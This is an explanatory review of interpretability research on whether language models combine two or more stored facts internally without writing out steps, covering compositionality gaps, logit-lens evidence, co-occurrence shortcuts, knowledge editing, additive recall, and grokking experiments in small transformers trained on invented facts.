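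The table shows the compositionality gap on four of the tasks, as a share of the examples where a model gets every separate hop right.

| Comparison | Gap for the first model | Gap for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

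Increasing model size narrows the gap less and less, and it doesn't shrink at all between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models and could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so the last two rows compare direct answers with written reasoning.

A model shown only the ten examples can fail because it hasn't worked out what they have in common, so some of the gap probably has nothing to do with joining facts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

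### Antonyms and film directors

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 to see whether the intermediate result appears on the way to the answer. They recorded each word's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word has the highest score in the vocabulary, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.1 if it comes tenth. They used the intermediate result's highest reciprocal rank across all layers and relevant token positions as a rough measure of how compositional the processing is. They included only examples in which the model answered the individual hops and the full question correctly, and only the 12 tasks with at least ten such examples.

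The antonym-then-Spanish task looks like a pipeline. For a word such as "bogus", the English antonym becomes readable first and its Spanish translation later. When the task is to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens shows no trace of the director before the year appears. Nearly all examples within each of these two tasks follow the same pattern. The lens results differ even between tasks with the same arithmetic structure, such as "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double".

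Across tasks, how readable the intermediate result is explains little of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). In four other models, r² ranges from 0.08 to 0.45. The intermediate result is also often readable when the final answer is wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models can reach correct answers with or without the intermediate step.

They also describe the distribution of scores as bimodal, since 82% of examples score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. This is weak evidence of bimodality, because the range between those limits covers only third to tenth place on a reciprocal-rank scale. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if the best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from first to last, nearly 90% of examples would fall outside that range. The contrast between the antonym and film tasks is much better evidence that the model handles some questions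 differently from others.

### One shift from film to year

Why would a model treat two tasks of the same form so differently? Khandelwal and Pavlick look for the reason in the geometry of the model's word vectors. In older word-vector systems, a single shift can represent a relation, so that the step from "France" to "Paris" is roughly the same as the step from "Italy" to "Rome". They tested whether one shift could cover a whole two-hop task:

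u(answer) ≈ e(input) + b

Here e(input) is the average embedding of the input's tokens, u(answer) is the output matrix's vector for the answer's first token, and b is a shift shared by every example in the task. The researchers estimated b from 100 examples and measured the fit on the rest by cosine similarity.

The better a single shift fits a task, the less readable the intermediate result tends to be (r² = 0.65). The relationship is about as strong in the other models. One plausible reading is that a model doesn't need the director if it can move from films to years in one step, and works hop by hop only where training hasn't produced such a step.

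The correlation is based on at most 12 tasks, three of which begin with the same antonyms. It also depends on the decoding method, because r² falls to 0.30 when Patchscopes replaces the logit lens. The geometry of the second hop alone gives an r² of 0.51, so the kind of answer may matter as much as how the model reaches it.

A shift can also fit well simply because the possible answers are similar. In Llama 3, the first token of "1942" is "194", so the possible first tokens for directors' birth years are a handful of decades, which probably have similar vectors. A rule that always predicted the average of these vectors would score quite well without using the film. Refitting the shift with each film paired with another film's answer would show how much of the fit comes from this similarity.

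### Unreadable or never computed

The director doesn't appear in the lens readings, but the model may still compute it. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that current methods decode only part of what a model represents.

The film task is an especially hard case for the lens. Antonyms are ordinary words and many are single tokens, but a director's name has several tokens, and the lens checks only the first, which for Martin Scorsese would be "Martin". A model could represent Scorsese in detail without favouring a first name he shares with many other people. The Patchscopes version generally gives similar results, but it also checks only a single token.

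Another problem is that the tokenizer splits "1942" into "194" and "2", and the readings cover only the computation up to "194". A film's age and style could be enough to suggest "194". The director might be needed only for the "2", which the model produces in the next forward pass.

In experiments on Claude models with the Jacobian lens, the part of a bridge entity that the lens could read influenced the answer far more than the part it couldn't. If the same is true of Llama 3, the model may hardly use a director whom the lens applied to it can't find. But the Claude experiments used a better lens than the Llama 3 ones and dealt mostly with single-token words.

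Khandelwal and Pavlick's causal check gives some evidence about whether the model uses the intermediate result. They paired tasks that share a first hop, such as antonym-then-Spanish and antonym-then-German. They copied the hidden state in which the intermediate result was most readable from a German run on one word and inserted it into a Spanish run on another word. If the copied state contains the German run's antonym and the Spanish run uses it, the Spanish translation of that antonym should become more likely.

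Copying the state lowered the original Spanish answer by an average of 0.95 on the paper's measure and raised the Spanish translation of the new antonym by only 0.20. The antonym's German translation rose by 0.24, so the copied state contained, along with the antonym, either the German answer or something about translating into German. The same problem is clearer in the arithmetic pair, where the copied state mainly promoted the final answer of the run it came from, which is not evidence for or against an intermediate step.

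The product tasks give the most direct evidence on whether an intermediate result that can't be detected was never computed. Inserting a state with a readable company changed the answer more in runs that already had a readable company than in runs without one. This suggests that the two groups of runs work differently, rather than the lens just failing to detect the company in one of them. However, the researchers inserted the state where readable intermediate results usually peak, so a run that keeps the company somewhere else would also look unaffected.

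The film task is the clearest example of direct processing, but it has the least causal evidence. No other task in the set starts from films, so it has no matching pair. A second film task, such as going from a film to its director's nationality, would allow the same check.

### Pairs that training text puts together

The obvious source of a direct link is training text that mentions the subject and the answer together. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, counted how often this happens in Wikipedia for 3,000 MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. More than two-thirds of the pairs appear together at least once. "Twitter" and "United States of America" do so 35,435 times, so a model could name the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO without knowing who the CEO is. By contrast, Nick Rimando, an American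 soccer player, never appears with London, the capital of the country where his sport originated.

These counts show only that a model had the opportunity to learn a shortcut. To look for signs that GPT-J used shortcuts, Ju and colleagues identified the neurons that most raised the probability of the right answer, then measured the overlap between those for a multi-hop question and those for its separate hops. The overlap was 2.9% for pairs that appear together more than ten times and 3.4% for rarer pairs. With chain of thought, the figures were 3.5% and 3.6%. The overlap is lower for the more frequent pairs, as expected if the model used shortcuts, but the differences are tiny. The overlap is below 4% even when the model writes out its steps, so a low overlap isn't a reliable sign that it skipped them.

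Evidence that models can skip the intermediate step comes from knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model's weights. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympics, and an edit changes the host to France. If the model finds the host continent by first recalling the host country, it should now answer "Europe". A stored link from the Olympics directly to Asia would survive the edit, so a model relying on that link would still answer "Asia".

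Ju and colleagues applied three editing methods to GPT-J and Llama 2 7B and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. In 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and method, the model answered all the edited single hops correctly but still gave the old answer to at least one wording of the multi-hop question. These failures more often involved subjects and answers that frequently appear together, particularly when all three wordings got the old answer.

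The old answer shows that the edit didn't reach the multi-hop computation, but not that the computation bypasses the country. A model may store the same fact in several places, and an edit may change only the copy used for direct questions. A pipeline working from an unchanged copy would still produce "Asia". Facts about famous subjects probably have more copies, so the link with frequency is consistent with both explanations.

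More recent work on editing suggests that how a model stores a new fact strongly affects whether it can use that fact in multi-hop reasoning. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models after teaching them new facts. With plain fine-tuning, the models score 0.26 to 0.30 on two-hop questions in which the new fact supplies the bridge entity. When it supplies the final answer instead, they score 0.76 to 0.80, although that comparison uses only 25 to 40 questions per model. A training method designed to make new facts usable by later computation raises the bridge-entity scores to 0.49–0.63. Old links between subject and answer could contribute to the remaining failures, but they were probably not the main obstacle in the cases this method fixed.

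Ju and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. For pairs that appear together more than ten times, they set to zero the neurons most important to the multi-hop question. Shortcut failures became rarer for every combination of model and editing method. In Llama 2 edited with MEMIT, they fell from 29.3% to 22.1%, but correct answers rose only from 17.5% to 20.1%. With MEND, shortcut failures in the same model fell by almost ten percentage points, and correct answers became slightly rarer. If the shortcut had been overriding a working pipeline, removing it should have turned most of the old answers into the new correct ones, but many apparently became other wrong answers. Zeroing the neurons that support an answer should make that answer less likely anyway, whether they belong to the shortcut or the pipeline.

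### Questions without a known shortcut

Another approach is to leave the model alone and remove the questions that allow a shortcut. The five researchers who ran the Stevie Wonder experiments did this in a later study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025), for which they built a dataset called SOCRATES. One of the paper's example questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could also give that answer because text often connects the American actress with her country.

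Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, as well as cases that a model could guess or answer from a partial match. Among the remaining questions for which a model knows both facts, they measured the share it answers correctly without written steps. This share, called latent composability, is the complement of the compositionality gap.

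The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Yang and colleagues also report that the same models did much better with chain of thought than when they answered directly, so the models often had the facts and could combine them in writing.

The 80% is hard to explain if models rely only on stored links between subject and answer. The filter can't be perfect, since developers rarely publish all their training data, but it would have to miss a great many pairs to produce a figure that high. But the 5% shows that a pipeline doesn't work on just any two facts a model has learned. Countries may be easy cases. There are few of them, and each appears in a vast number of contexts in the training data, so a model has many chances to learn facts about it in a form that later layers can use.

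Models also formed a readable bridge entity more often on the types of question with higher latent composability. Khandelwal and Pavlick, by contrast, found that readable intermediate results have little to do with accuracy, but they didn't remove questions with shortcuts. A model can answer those questions correctly whether or not it represents the bridge entity. Once they are removed, correct answers should depend on representing it, so accuracy should be higher where the bridge entity is readable more often. Other differences between the studies, such as the prompts and the models, could also contribute to the apparent conflict.

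### Two votes for Austin

Removing pairs that appear together doesn't rule out additive recall, which needs only looser associations. A French singer's name could still make a French politician a more likely answer, even if the two names have never appeared on the same page.

The evidence for additive recall comes from single facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the open model Pythia 2.8B. They calculated how much each MLP layer and each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) adds to each word's final score. They also split each attention head's contribution into the part that comes from the subject's tokens and the part that comes from the relation's words.

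Subject heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related words such as "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of the relation in the prompt. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads read from "country" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of many countries without favouring the right one. Most of these components can't produce the answer alone, but "Italy" gets the highest total score because it is raised through both the subject and the relation.

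Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with divisibility by six. One circuit adds a point if a number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by three, and a constant subtracts 1.5 points. Only multiples of six end up above zero, although no circuit tests for divisibility by six. They speculate that models tend to use such solutions because they need fewer successive steps.

They tested only single facts, in a small handwritten dataset, and mostly measured direct effects on the output. Whether two-hop questions work the same way is a separate matter. With invented scores, additive recall on the Dallas prompt might look like this:

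| Word | Linked to Dallas | State capitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Austin | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sacramento | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Albany | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Houston scores highest for Dallas alone and Sacramento for "capital" alone, but Austin has the highest total, so the model never has to identify Texas. It can also compute both sets of scores in the same layers, which avoids finishing the first hop too late for the second. This is closer to parallel hops in the strong sense than anything in the Dallas graph, though nothing here really counts as a second hop.

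Swapping Texas for California distinguishes additive recall from a pipeline. The swap leaves both columns of the table unchanged, so if recall were purely additive, "Austin" should still be the top answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead gave "Sacramento" 97%, which is strong evidence against purely additive recall from Dallas, at least for that model and prompt.

But the same model may still use addition in the second hop, where the Texas and "say a capital" features work together. If the Texas features raise the scores of all answers linked to Texas, the last step is also a sum, with a contribution from Texas in place of one from Dallas. Both accounts can therefore include addition. They differ on whether the first contribution comes directly from the subject, Dallas, or through the bridge entity, Texas.

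Researchers can also test this without access to the model's internals, by choosing subjects with strong ties to a wrong answer of the right type. For example, the British actress Emma Watson was born in Paris. If the question is which currency is used in the country where she was born, a pipeline should produce the euro, while additive recall is likely to produce the pound. The test should include only people whose country of birth the model correctly identifies, since a pipeline that got Watson's country of birth wrong could also produce the pound. Llama 2's answer that Giorgio Chinaglia's sport comes from Italy looks like an error of this sort. A stored link between Chinaglia and Italy would produce the same error, so such errors are evidence against a pipeline but do not show which alternative mechanism caused them.

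A more exact test uses the structure of the sum. In a purely additive model,

score(word) = D(subject, word) + R(relation, word)

Changing the subject alters D but not R. Suppose Oakland adds 4 points to Sacramento and none to Austin. Replacing Dallas with Oakland then changes Austin's lead over Sacramento from 3 points to −5, a shift of 8. The shift should be the same whether the question asks for the state's capital, its governor or its largest city. In a pipeline, the shift should be large when the question asks for the capital and much smaller when it asks for the governor, where neither city is a sensible answer.

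Real models won't match the formula exactly. The mixed heads in Pythia combine the two sources, and the attention of some subject heads depends on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The important quantity is how much the shift varies from one relation to another, which anyone who can see a model's output scores could measure.

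### Success rates without written steps in 2026

*ImplicitHop* (October 2026) tests DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with their reasoning mode switched off, on Wikidata questions for which the models know every separate fact. They correctly answer 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but none gets above 12% on questions with four or more hops.

This fall is steeper than independent errors would produce. A two-hop question requires one join between facts, and a four-hop question requires three. If each join succeeded 64% of the time, a model would still answer about 26% of four-hop questions. Later joins seem to be harder than earlier ones, as one would expect if the model runs out of layers. Direct links and broad early recall could in theory let a model answer long questions without going through every hop, but these results suggest that they rarely do.

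*Omanic* (March 2026) reports a similar level of success on its own multi-hop questions. When a model gets every separate hop of a question right, it still answers the full question correctly only about 60% of the time if it has to reply directly. Chain of thought helps most when the model knows all the facts, and the benefit drops to about zero when it gets three of the hops wrong. Writing out the steps evidently helps a model combine facts but can't make up for facts it doesn't have.

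Models can follow a chain without writing out the steps, so the difficulty isn't a general inability to do so. When the prompt supplies the facts, the three models in *ImplicitHop* correctly answer at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. In *Think Fast* (2026), the best models reliably follow data through five or six hops without written steps, though the lookup task seems to test tracking more than recall.

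The results from memory are not far from those of older models. Llama 3 405B correctly answered 61% of the questions whose hops it knew on Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks, a gap of 39%. The questions differ between studies, so these results can't establish a trend. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that the gap between answers with and without written reasoning may be shrinking in frontier models. Even a clear improvement would be ambiguous, because a larger model may both memorise more direct links and get better at joining facts. Tests with invented facts avoid this ambiguity.

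## Models trained on invented facts

Suppose a researcher invents a man called Russ, whose wife, Hay, was born in a town called Showing. No text on the internet links this Russ to Showing. If a model learns of the marriage from one document and the birthplace from another, and can then immediately name the town where Russ's spouse was born, it must have joined the two facts, because neither a direct route nor additive recall could give the answer.

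Some researchers teach invented facts to existing language models, while others train small transformers from scratch on invented facts alone. Training from scratch gives researchers far more control, and most of what we know about why models fail to combine facts comes from these small models.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o (continued their training on a small set of new text). They invented 693 chains like the one from Russ to Showing. For 450 of these, the training data contained the two separate facts and the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps, so the models could learn how such questions work. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts. Each item appeared in 30 wordings, for a total of 68,580 question-answer pairs.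 The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

All four models recalled the separate facts, and they could generally combine them when allowed to write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. Llama and Qwen weren't close to the right answer either, since they assigned the correct town about the same probability as a town taken at random from another question.

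The order in which the layers store the facts can't be the only cause. If facts ended up in random layers, the marriage would come before the birthplace in about half of the pairs, so accuracy should be near 50%. The researchers tried to force the right order in Llama by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. The probability of the correct towns rose slightly but stayed close to chance.

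In another experiment, the researchers changed the training objective to reward Llama for making "Hay" readable in layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes her. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a readable bridge entity would have been enough.

Llama did beat chance when both facts about a chain always appeared in the same training document. This is only weak evidence for latent reasoning, although the paper counts it as an example. The researchers point out that a document that mentions Russ and later Showing trains the model to predict one from the other, which is how a direct route would form. When they put facts about ten other chains between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance.

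### One invented fact and one real one

The result was different when only the first fact was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that the favorite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. They then asked for the creator or release year of her favorite language without naming it, so Llama had to draw the second fact from its earlier training. The experiment used 17 sets of around 20 invented facts each and 63 types of two-hop question.

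Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. If it could succeed only on questions whose real fact it could recall, it answered roughly 30% of those questions.

Some sets of invented facts allow more shortcuts than others. In one of the paper's examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could do better than chance on a set like that by guessing from the name. A favorite programming language is much safer, since nothing about Nadia's name suggests Scala. The second step might still be a lookup or a sum of associations, but any connection between Nadia and Scala's creator has to go through Scala.

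This success changed the paper's message. An earlier version, *The Two-Hop Curse*, claimed in its subtitle that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The revised version still reports that models fail when both facts are invented, but concludes that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning".

Balesni and colleagues take this as a warning about much of the literature. Success on real questions can be spurious because the model may have memorised the answer or seen the two facts together, and failure on invented questions can be spurious because brief fine-tuning is very different from how a model learns most of its facts. They ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases as explanations for the contrast between their two set-ups, but did not identify the cause.

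They guess that the failure comes from how the model represents Hay. Learning about the marriage trains it to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning about the birthplace trains it to use "Hay" as an input. An internal state that works for one purpose may be useless for the other. Experiments on small models give this idea some support and also suggest a simpler reason for the failure.

### Generalising long after the training data is fitted

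Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on a random network of 40,000 facts. The network has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and each entity is the subject of 20 facts. Facts and questions are written with one token per entity or relation instead of in English. In this format, a two-hop question about real places would read "Dallas, state, capital", and the model would have to predict "Austin".

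The training data contained each of the 40,000 facts on its own. It also contained two-hop questions, which the researchers built from only 95% of the facts, the practised facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in the two-hop training questions. One test set combined practised facts in new ways, and the other combined isolated facts with each other.

The main run used about 274,000 two-hop training questions, or 7.2 for every practised fact. The model fitted the training data with over 99% accuracy after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it got at most 9.2% of the new combinations of practised facts right. Most people would stop training there, but the researchers continued for around 50 times as many steps, and accuracy on these combinations climbed to almost 100%. At 512 examples per step, this took more than a thousand passes through the data. Improvement long after a model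 has fitted its training data is known as grokking.

The delay depends on the ratio of two-hop questions to facts. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not shorten the delay. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed at zero in every setting, even after two million steps.

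### How a pipeline replaces memorised answers

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to see what had changed inside the model, and found that after grokking it works in two stages. For "Dallas, state, capital", the lower layers retrieve Texas at the position of "state" by layer 5. Up to that layer, the position of "capital" encodes only the relation. The upper layers then combine the two and produce Austin. They call this the generalising circuit, and it is one of the clearest examples of a two-stage pipeline in the literature.

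Before grokking, the bridge entity was already readable in layer 5, but replacing the hidden state there hardly affected the answer. The model had apparently memorised each training question together with its answer. With further training, that state's effect on the answer grew considerably.

According to Wang and colleagues, the model abandons memorised answers that already work because the pipeline requires less storage. In the main run, memorising everything means storing 40,000 facts and about 274,000 answers, while the pipeline needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the model's weights and so favours solutions that need less storage. In line with this explanation, stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner. During the changeover, the model can presumably answer a training question through both the memorised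 link and the growing pipeline, which would be a case of parallel routes.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the layer-5 state represents the bridge entity. Using the same kind of artificial world, they copied this state from one two-hop question into another. For example, if the state from a question about the capital of Texas represents Texas, copying it into a question about another state's governor should make the model name the governor of Texas. If it instead holds the first question's answer, the model should say Austin. The bridge entity transferred mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, and only once the model could generalise.

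The logit lens gave the bridge entity as its top reading for 92.1% of practised facts while the model was still memorising, and for 98.8% once it could answer new combinations. In this model, a readable bridge entity is therefore almost no evidence that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues found a better sign, which was the similarity of the layer-5 states when different questions led to the same bridge entity. These states became more similar as accuracy on new combinations rose, although in three-hop tasks and larger models they aligned long before accuracy improved. A consistent representation of a bridge entity such as Texas seems necessary for the second hop but doesn't ensure that the model has learned that hop.

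### Why the second fact needs another copy

The staged circuit also explains why the model fails on isolated facts. Suppose it learns "Texas, capital, Austin" as a single fact. When a prompt starts with "Texas", the lower layers can use the fact immediately, so it only needs to be stored there. In the two-hop question, Texas doesn't become available until layer 5, after those layers have run, so the second hop needs another copy of the fact in the later layers.

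Training creates a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact is used as a second hop. When a two-hop training question uses Texas's capital this way, the upper-layer copy helps the model answer. If the fact only ever appears on its own, the copy in the lower layers is sufficient, and training doesn't push the model to store it again. Wang and colleagues checked that the first hop still works for isolated facts, since layer 5 represents the right bridge entity. But the upper layers lack the fact needed for the second hop.

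If this is right, an isolated fact should cause trouble in the second hop but not in the first. Wang and colleagues' test used isolated facts for both hops, so it couldn't show the difference. Ye and colleagues tested each hop separately and found three phases of learning:

1. The model memorises the training data.
2. It learns to answer new combinations of practised facts.
3. Much later, it also learns to answer questions in which the first fact is isolated and the second is practised.

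The model never correctly answered questions with an isolated second fact. In a more specific test, the researchers picked certain facts and removed only the training questions that used them as the second hop, keeping those that used them as the first. The model failed on new questions that needed these facts in the second hop, while its performance on all others was unaffected. It also learned to use a fact in the second hop sooner when more training questions used it that way. The model learns second-hop lookups fact by fact, rather than acquiring a general ability to look up whatever it knows about a bridge entity.

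By contrast, the separate facts were not necessary. A model that saw only two-hop questions still learned to answer new combinations, but took longer. The third phase also depended on the share of facts practised, appearing at 80% but not at 50% or 30%.

These findings make the fine-tuning results much easier to explain. In the 243 test chains about Russ and the other fictional people, both facts were isolated, so the expected accuracy, judging by the small models, is zero. Nadia's favorite language is also an isolated fact, but it is in the first hop. The second hop uses real facts about Scala, which Llama may well have had to use in this way during its original training. Ye and colleagues' model eventually learned this combination.

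The fine-tuning data also did little to favour a pipeline over memorisation. It had one two-hop chain for every two practised facts, a ratio of 0.5, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main run. Composition would save no storage, because answering the 450 training chains that way would require extra copies of up to 450 birthplaces, while memorising them would require storing 450 answers.

### Comparisons need only one copy

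Wang and colleagues also trained the model to compare two entities, as in "Who is older, Ann or Ben?" This world has 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and they again kept 10% of the facts isolated. The model still needed grokking, but this time it also learned to compare entities whose facts were isolated.

The difference is where the model looks up the facts. Ann's age doesn't depend on Ben's, so the lower layers can retrieve both at once, each at its own position. The upper layers then compare the two numbers without looking up any facts about an entity. One copy of each fact in the lower layers is therefore enough, and isolated facts are stored there too, along with practised ones.

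Wang and colleagues call this a parallel circuit. A comparison question names both subjects, so the model runs the two lookups side by side and then compares the results. Because the question has no bridge entity, the circuit isn't evidence for parallel hops in questions like the one about Dallas.

In a harder version, the training data omitted some entities' attribute values and gave only comparisons between these entities and others. The model still compared these entities with each other correctly in 99.3% of cases. It had inferred most of the missing values during training and could recall them like values stated in the training data. This complicates the distinction between recall and reasoning, because a fact that a model retrieves in one step may itself have been inferred during training.

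### Missing facts or the wrong format

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers a somewhat different diagnosis, based on the same kind of random world and an eight-layer model. When the model answers a single-fact question such as "Texas, capital", the lower layers do the entire lookup. They have produced "Austin" by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In the two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the capital of Texas themselves, which training on single facts never teaches them to do.

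Two experiments support this. For single facts, a linear rule can predict the final vector almost perfectly from the layer-5 vector, so the upper layers do little more than apply a fixed conversion. The same kind of rule fits two-hop questions much less well. In the second experiment, the researchers blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. Stopping the relation's position from attending to the subject hardly changed single-fact accuracy, but stopping the second relation's position from attending to the first's reduced two-hop accuracy almost to zero.

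This explanation is more compatible with the double-storage account than it may seem, because it describes why the second copy never forms. But the paper puts more emphasis on format, arguing that the upper layers receive Texas as an internal state that does not resemble the input token "Texas". In the standard model, the similarity between the two at corresponding points in the network is nearly zero.

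As a first remedy, the researchers continued training the upper layers on isolated facts, presented as pairs of internal states. This substantially improved accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact. However, the training also gave the upper layers the facts they were missing according to the double-storage account, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

Further experiments in the appendix separate storage from format more clearly. In one, the researchers kept the standard training but also fed the token embeddings of all single facts directly into the fifth layer. In another, they trained the upper and lower halves of the network separately on the single facts, alongside the usual two-hop questions. The table shows accuracy according to which of the two facts was isolated, and includes results for the looped model described below.

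| Isolated fact | Standard training | Upper half also trained on facts | Halves trained separately on facts | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop only | Over 80% | About 6% | 25% | 97% |
| Second hop only | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | High | 97% |
| Both hops | Almost 0% | About 4% | 15% | 84% |

Training the upper half on the facts almost completely fixes the second hop, as the double-storage account predicts. But it severely reduces accuracy on questions with an isolated first fact, most of which the standard model could answer. The upper half now has every fact it needs, so the bridge entity probably arrives in a form it can't use. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The later layers need the fact, and the earlier layers have to deliver the bridge entity in a form the later layers can use to retrieve it.

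This may also be why the forced layer order didn't help Llama. The forced order put the birthplaces in later layers, but the marriages were isolated facts as well. In the closest small-model experiment, accuracy with that combination was about 4%.

### Running the same layers twice

The looped model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* avoids the problem by running through the same four layers twice, with the same weights each time. Any fact it can look up in the first pass is therefore also available in the second, without another copy. Sharing weights also pushes the model to represent an internally derived Texas much like the word "Texas" in the input. The similarity measure, which runs from −1 to 1, was practically zero in the standard model and is 0.81 in the looped one.

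Wang and colleagues had already tried the same kind of sharing in 2024. With it, their model learned to combine isolated facts, but much more slowly than it learned to combine practised ones.

The newer study also tests a Llama-style architecture and natural-language questions built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of real facts. The looped models correctly answered 74% to 79% of these questions when the second fact was isolated and 62% to 66% when both facts were. With artificial facts, the Llama-style version scored 83% and 54% respectively, so the GPT-style results in the table are the best case. The appendix also gives lower figures for the GPT-style looped model, about 80% for an isolated first fact and 60% for two isolated facts. Accuracy also depends on depth, as a four-layer looped model correctly answered only around 10% of questions with two isolated facts.

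With looping, the model still derives the bridge entity before it starts on the answer, in layer 6 of 8, so the hops remain sequential. The loop gives the second hop access to the same stored facts as the first, much as back-patching does by hand in a trained model. The researchers tested only one repetition and only two-hop questions, and longer chains would probably need more passes.

### More hops need far more examples

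*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* examines how much training a longer chain takes, using the smallest version of GPT-2, trained from scratch on invented people. Short profiles state facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and the questions combine two, three or four of these facts. The larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, and the smaller one has 250 people and 10 relations. The test questions are always combinations that the model hasn't seen.

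The table shows the smallest amount of training data, among the sizes tried, that gave an accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 questions | 20,000 questions |
| 3 | 20,000 questions | 200,000 questions |
| 4 | 80,000 questions | 2,000,000 questions |

The model barely learns when it has too little training data. On four-hop questions in the larger dataset, it reached 6.3% accuracy with a million training questions and 100% with two million.

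The researchers describe the growth as exponential. That is plausible, but they tested only three chain lengths and a coarse set of data sizes, and they tried no smaller amount for two hops. In the larger dataset, the model needs many more examples for longer chains, but these make up a smaller share of all possible questions, because the number of possible questions grows by a factor of 20 with each hop. The training questions cover 50% of all possible two-hop questions, 25% of three-hop questions and 12.5% of four-hop questions.

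Long chains need a lot of training data more because of the number of relation combinations than because of the number of facts in each chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the 20,000 examples that had been enough for two hops. Training on shorter chains before longer ones also considerably reduced the data needed, while mixing them helped much less.

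In a model that succeeds at four-hop reasoning, each bridge entity appears in a deeper layer than the one before it, so longer chains also need more layers. This is again a staged pipeline, with no sign that a later hop starts without the previous hop's result.

These tasks are easier in one respect than those in the random networks. The people belong to five groups, every question starts with someone in the first group, and each relation leads to the next group, so a given fact always comes at the same place in a chain. The model can store facts about the first group in early layers and facts about the second in later ones, and it doesn't need a second copy of a fact for use at a different hop. In ordinary text, a fact about Texas can come first in one question and last in another, so these figures may understate how much training a chain of real facts takes.

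### From random networks to real language

Researchers can establish causes with small models in a way they can't by studying Llama or Claude, because they can remove one fact from one role in the training data, retrain, and see exactly which questions fail. The experiments also show that a transformer can develop a two-stage pipeline when trained only on questions and answers, with no intermediate steps written out.

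These experiments are much weaker evidence of how often a pretrained model relies on its pipeline. Random networks of invented facts remove the alternatives almost by design. The subject gives no general clue to the answer, whereas Dallas is a clue to Austin, so a small model has little to gain from additive recall. Each subject and relation also lead to exactly one bridge entity, so the experiments don't test whether a model would carry several candidates when it is unsure.

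Word order also differs. In the random networks, the second relation always comes last, so it can't influence the state in which the model represents the bridge entity, whereas "capital" can in the usual Dallas prompt. The long delay before grokking may also be specific to these experiments, since a high enough ratio of two-hop questions to facts removes it. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for large models' training text. Ye and colleagues describe their results as preliminary guidance for understanding large models.

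Still, we can compare predictions based on the small models with results from large ones. If models learn second-hop lookups fact by fact, they should do best with entities that often serve as bridges in text. The SOCRATES results fit this prediction well, since the best models did far better when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. Writers often refer to countries indirectly, as in "the capital of the singer's home country", but do this much less with years.

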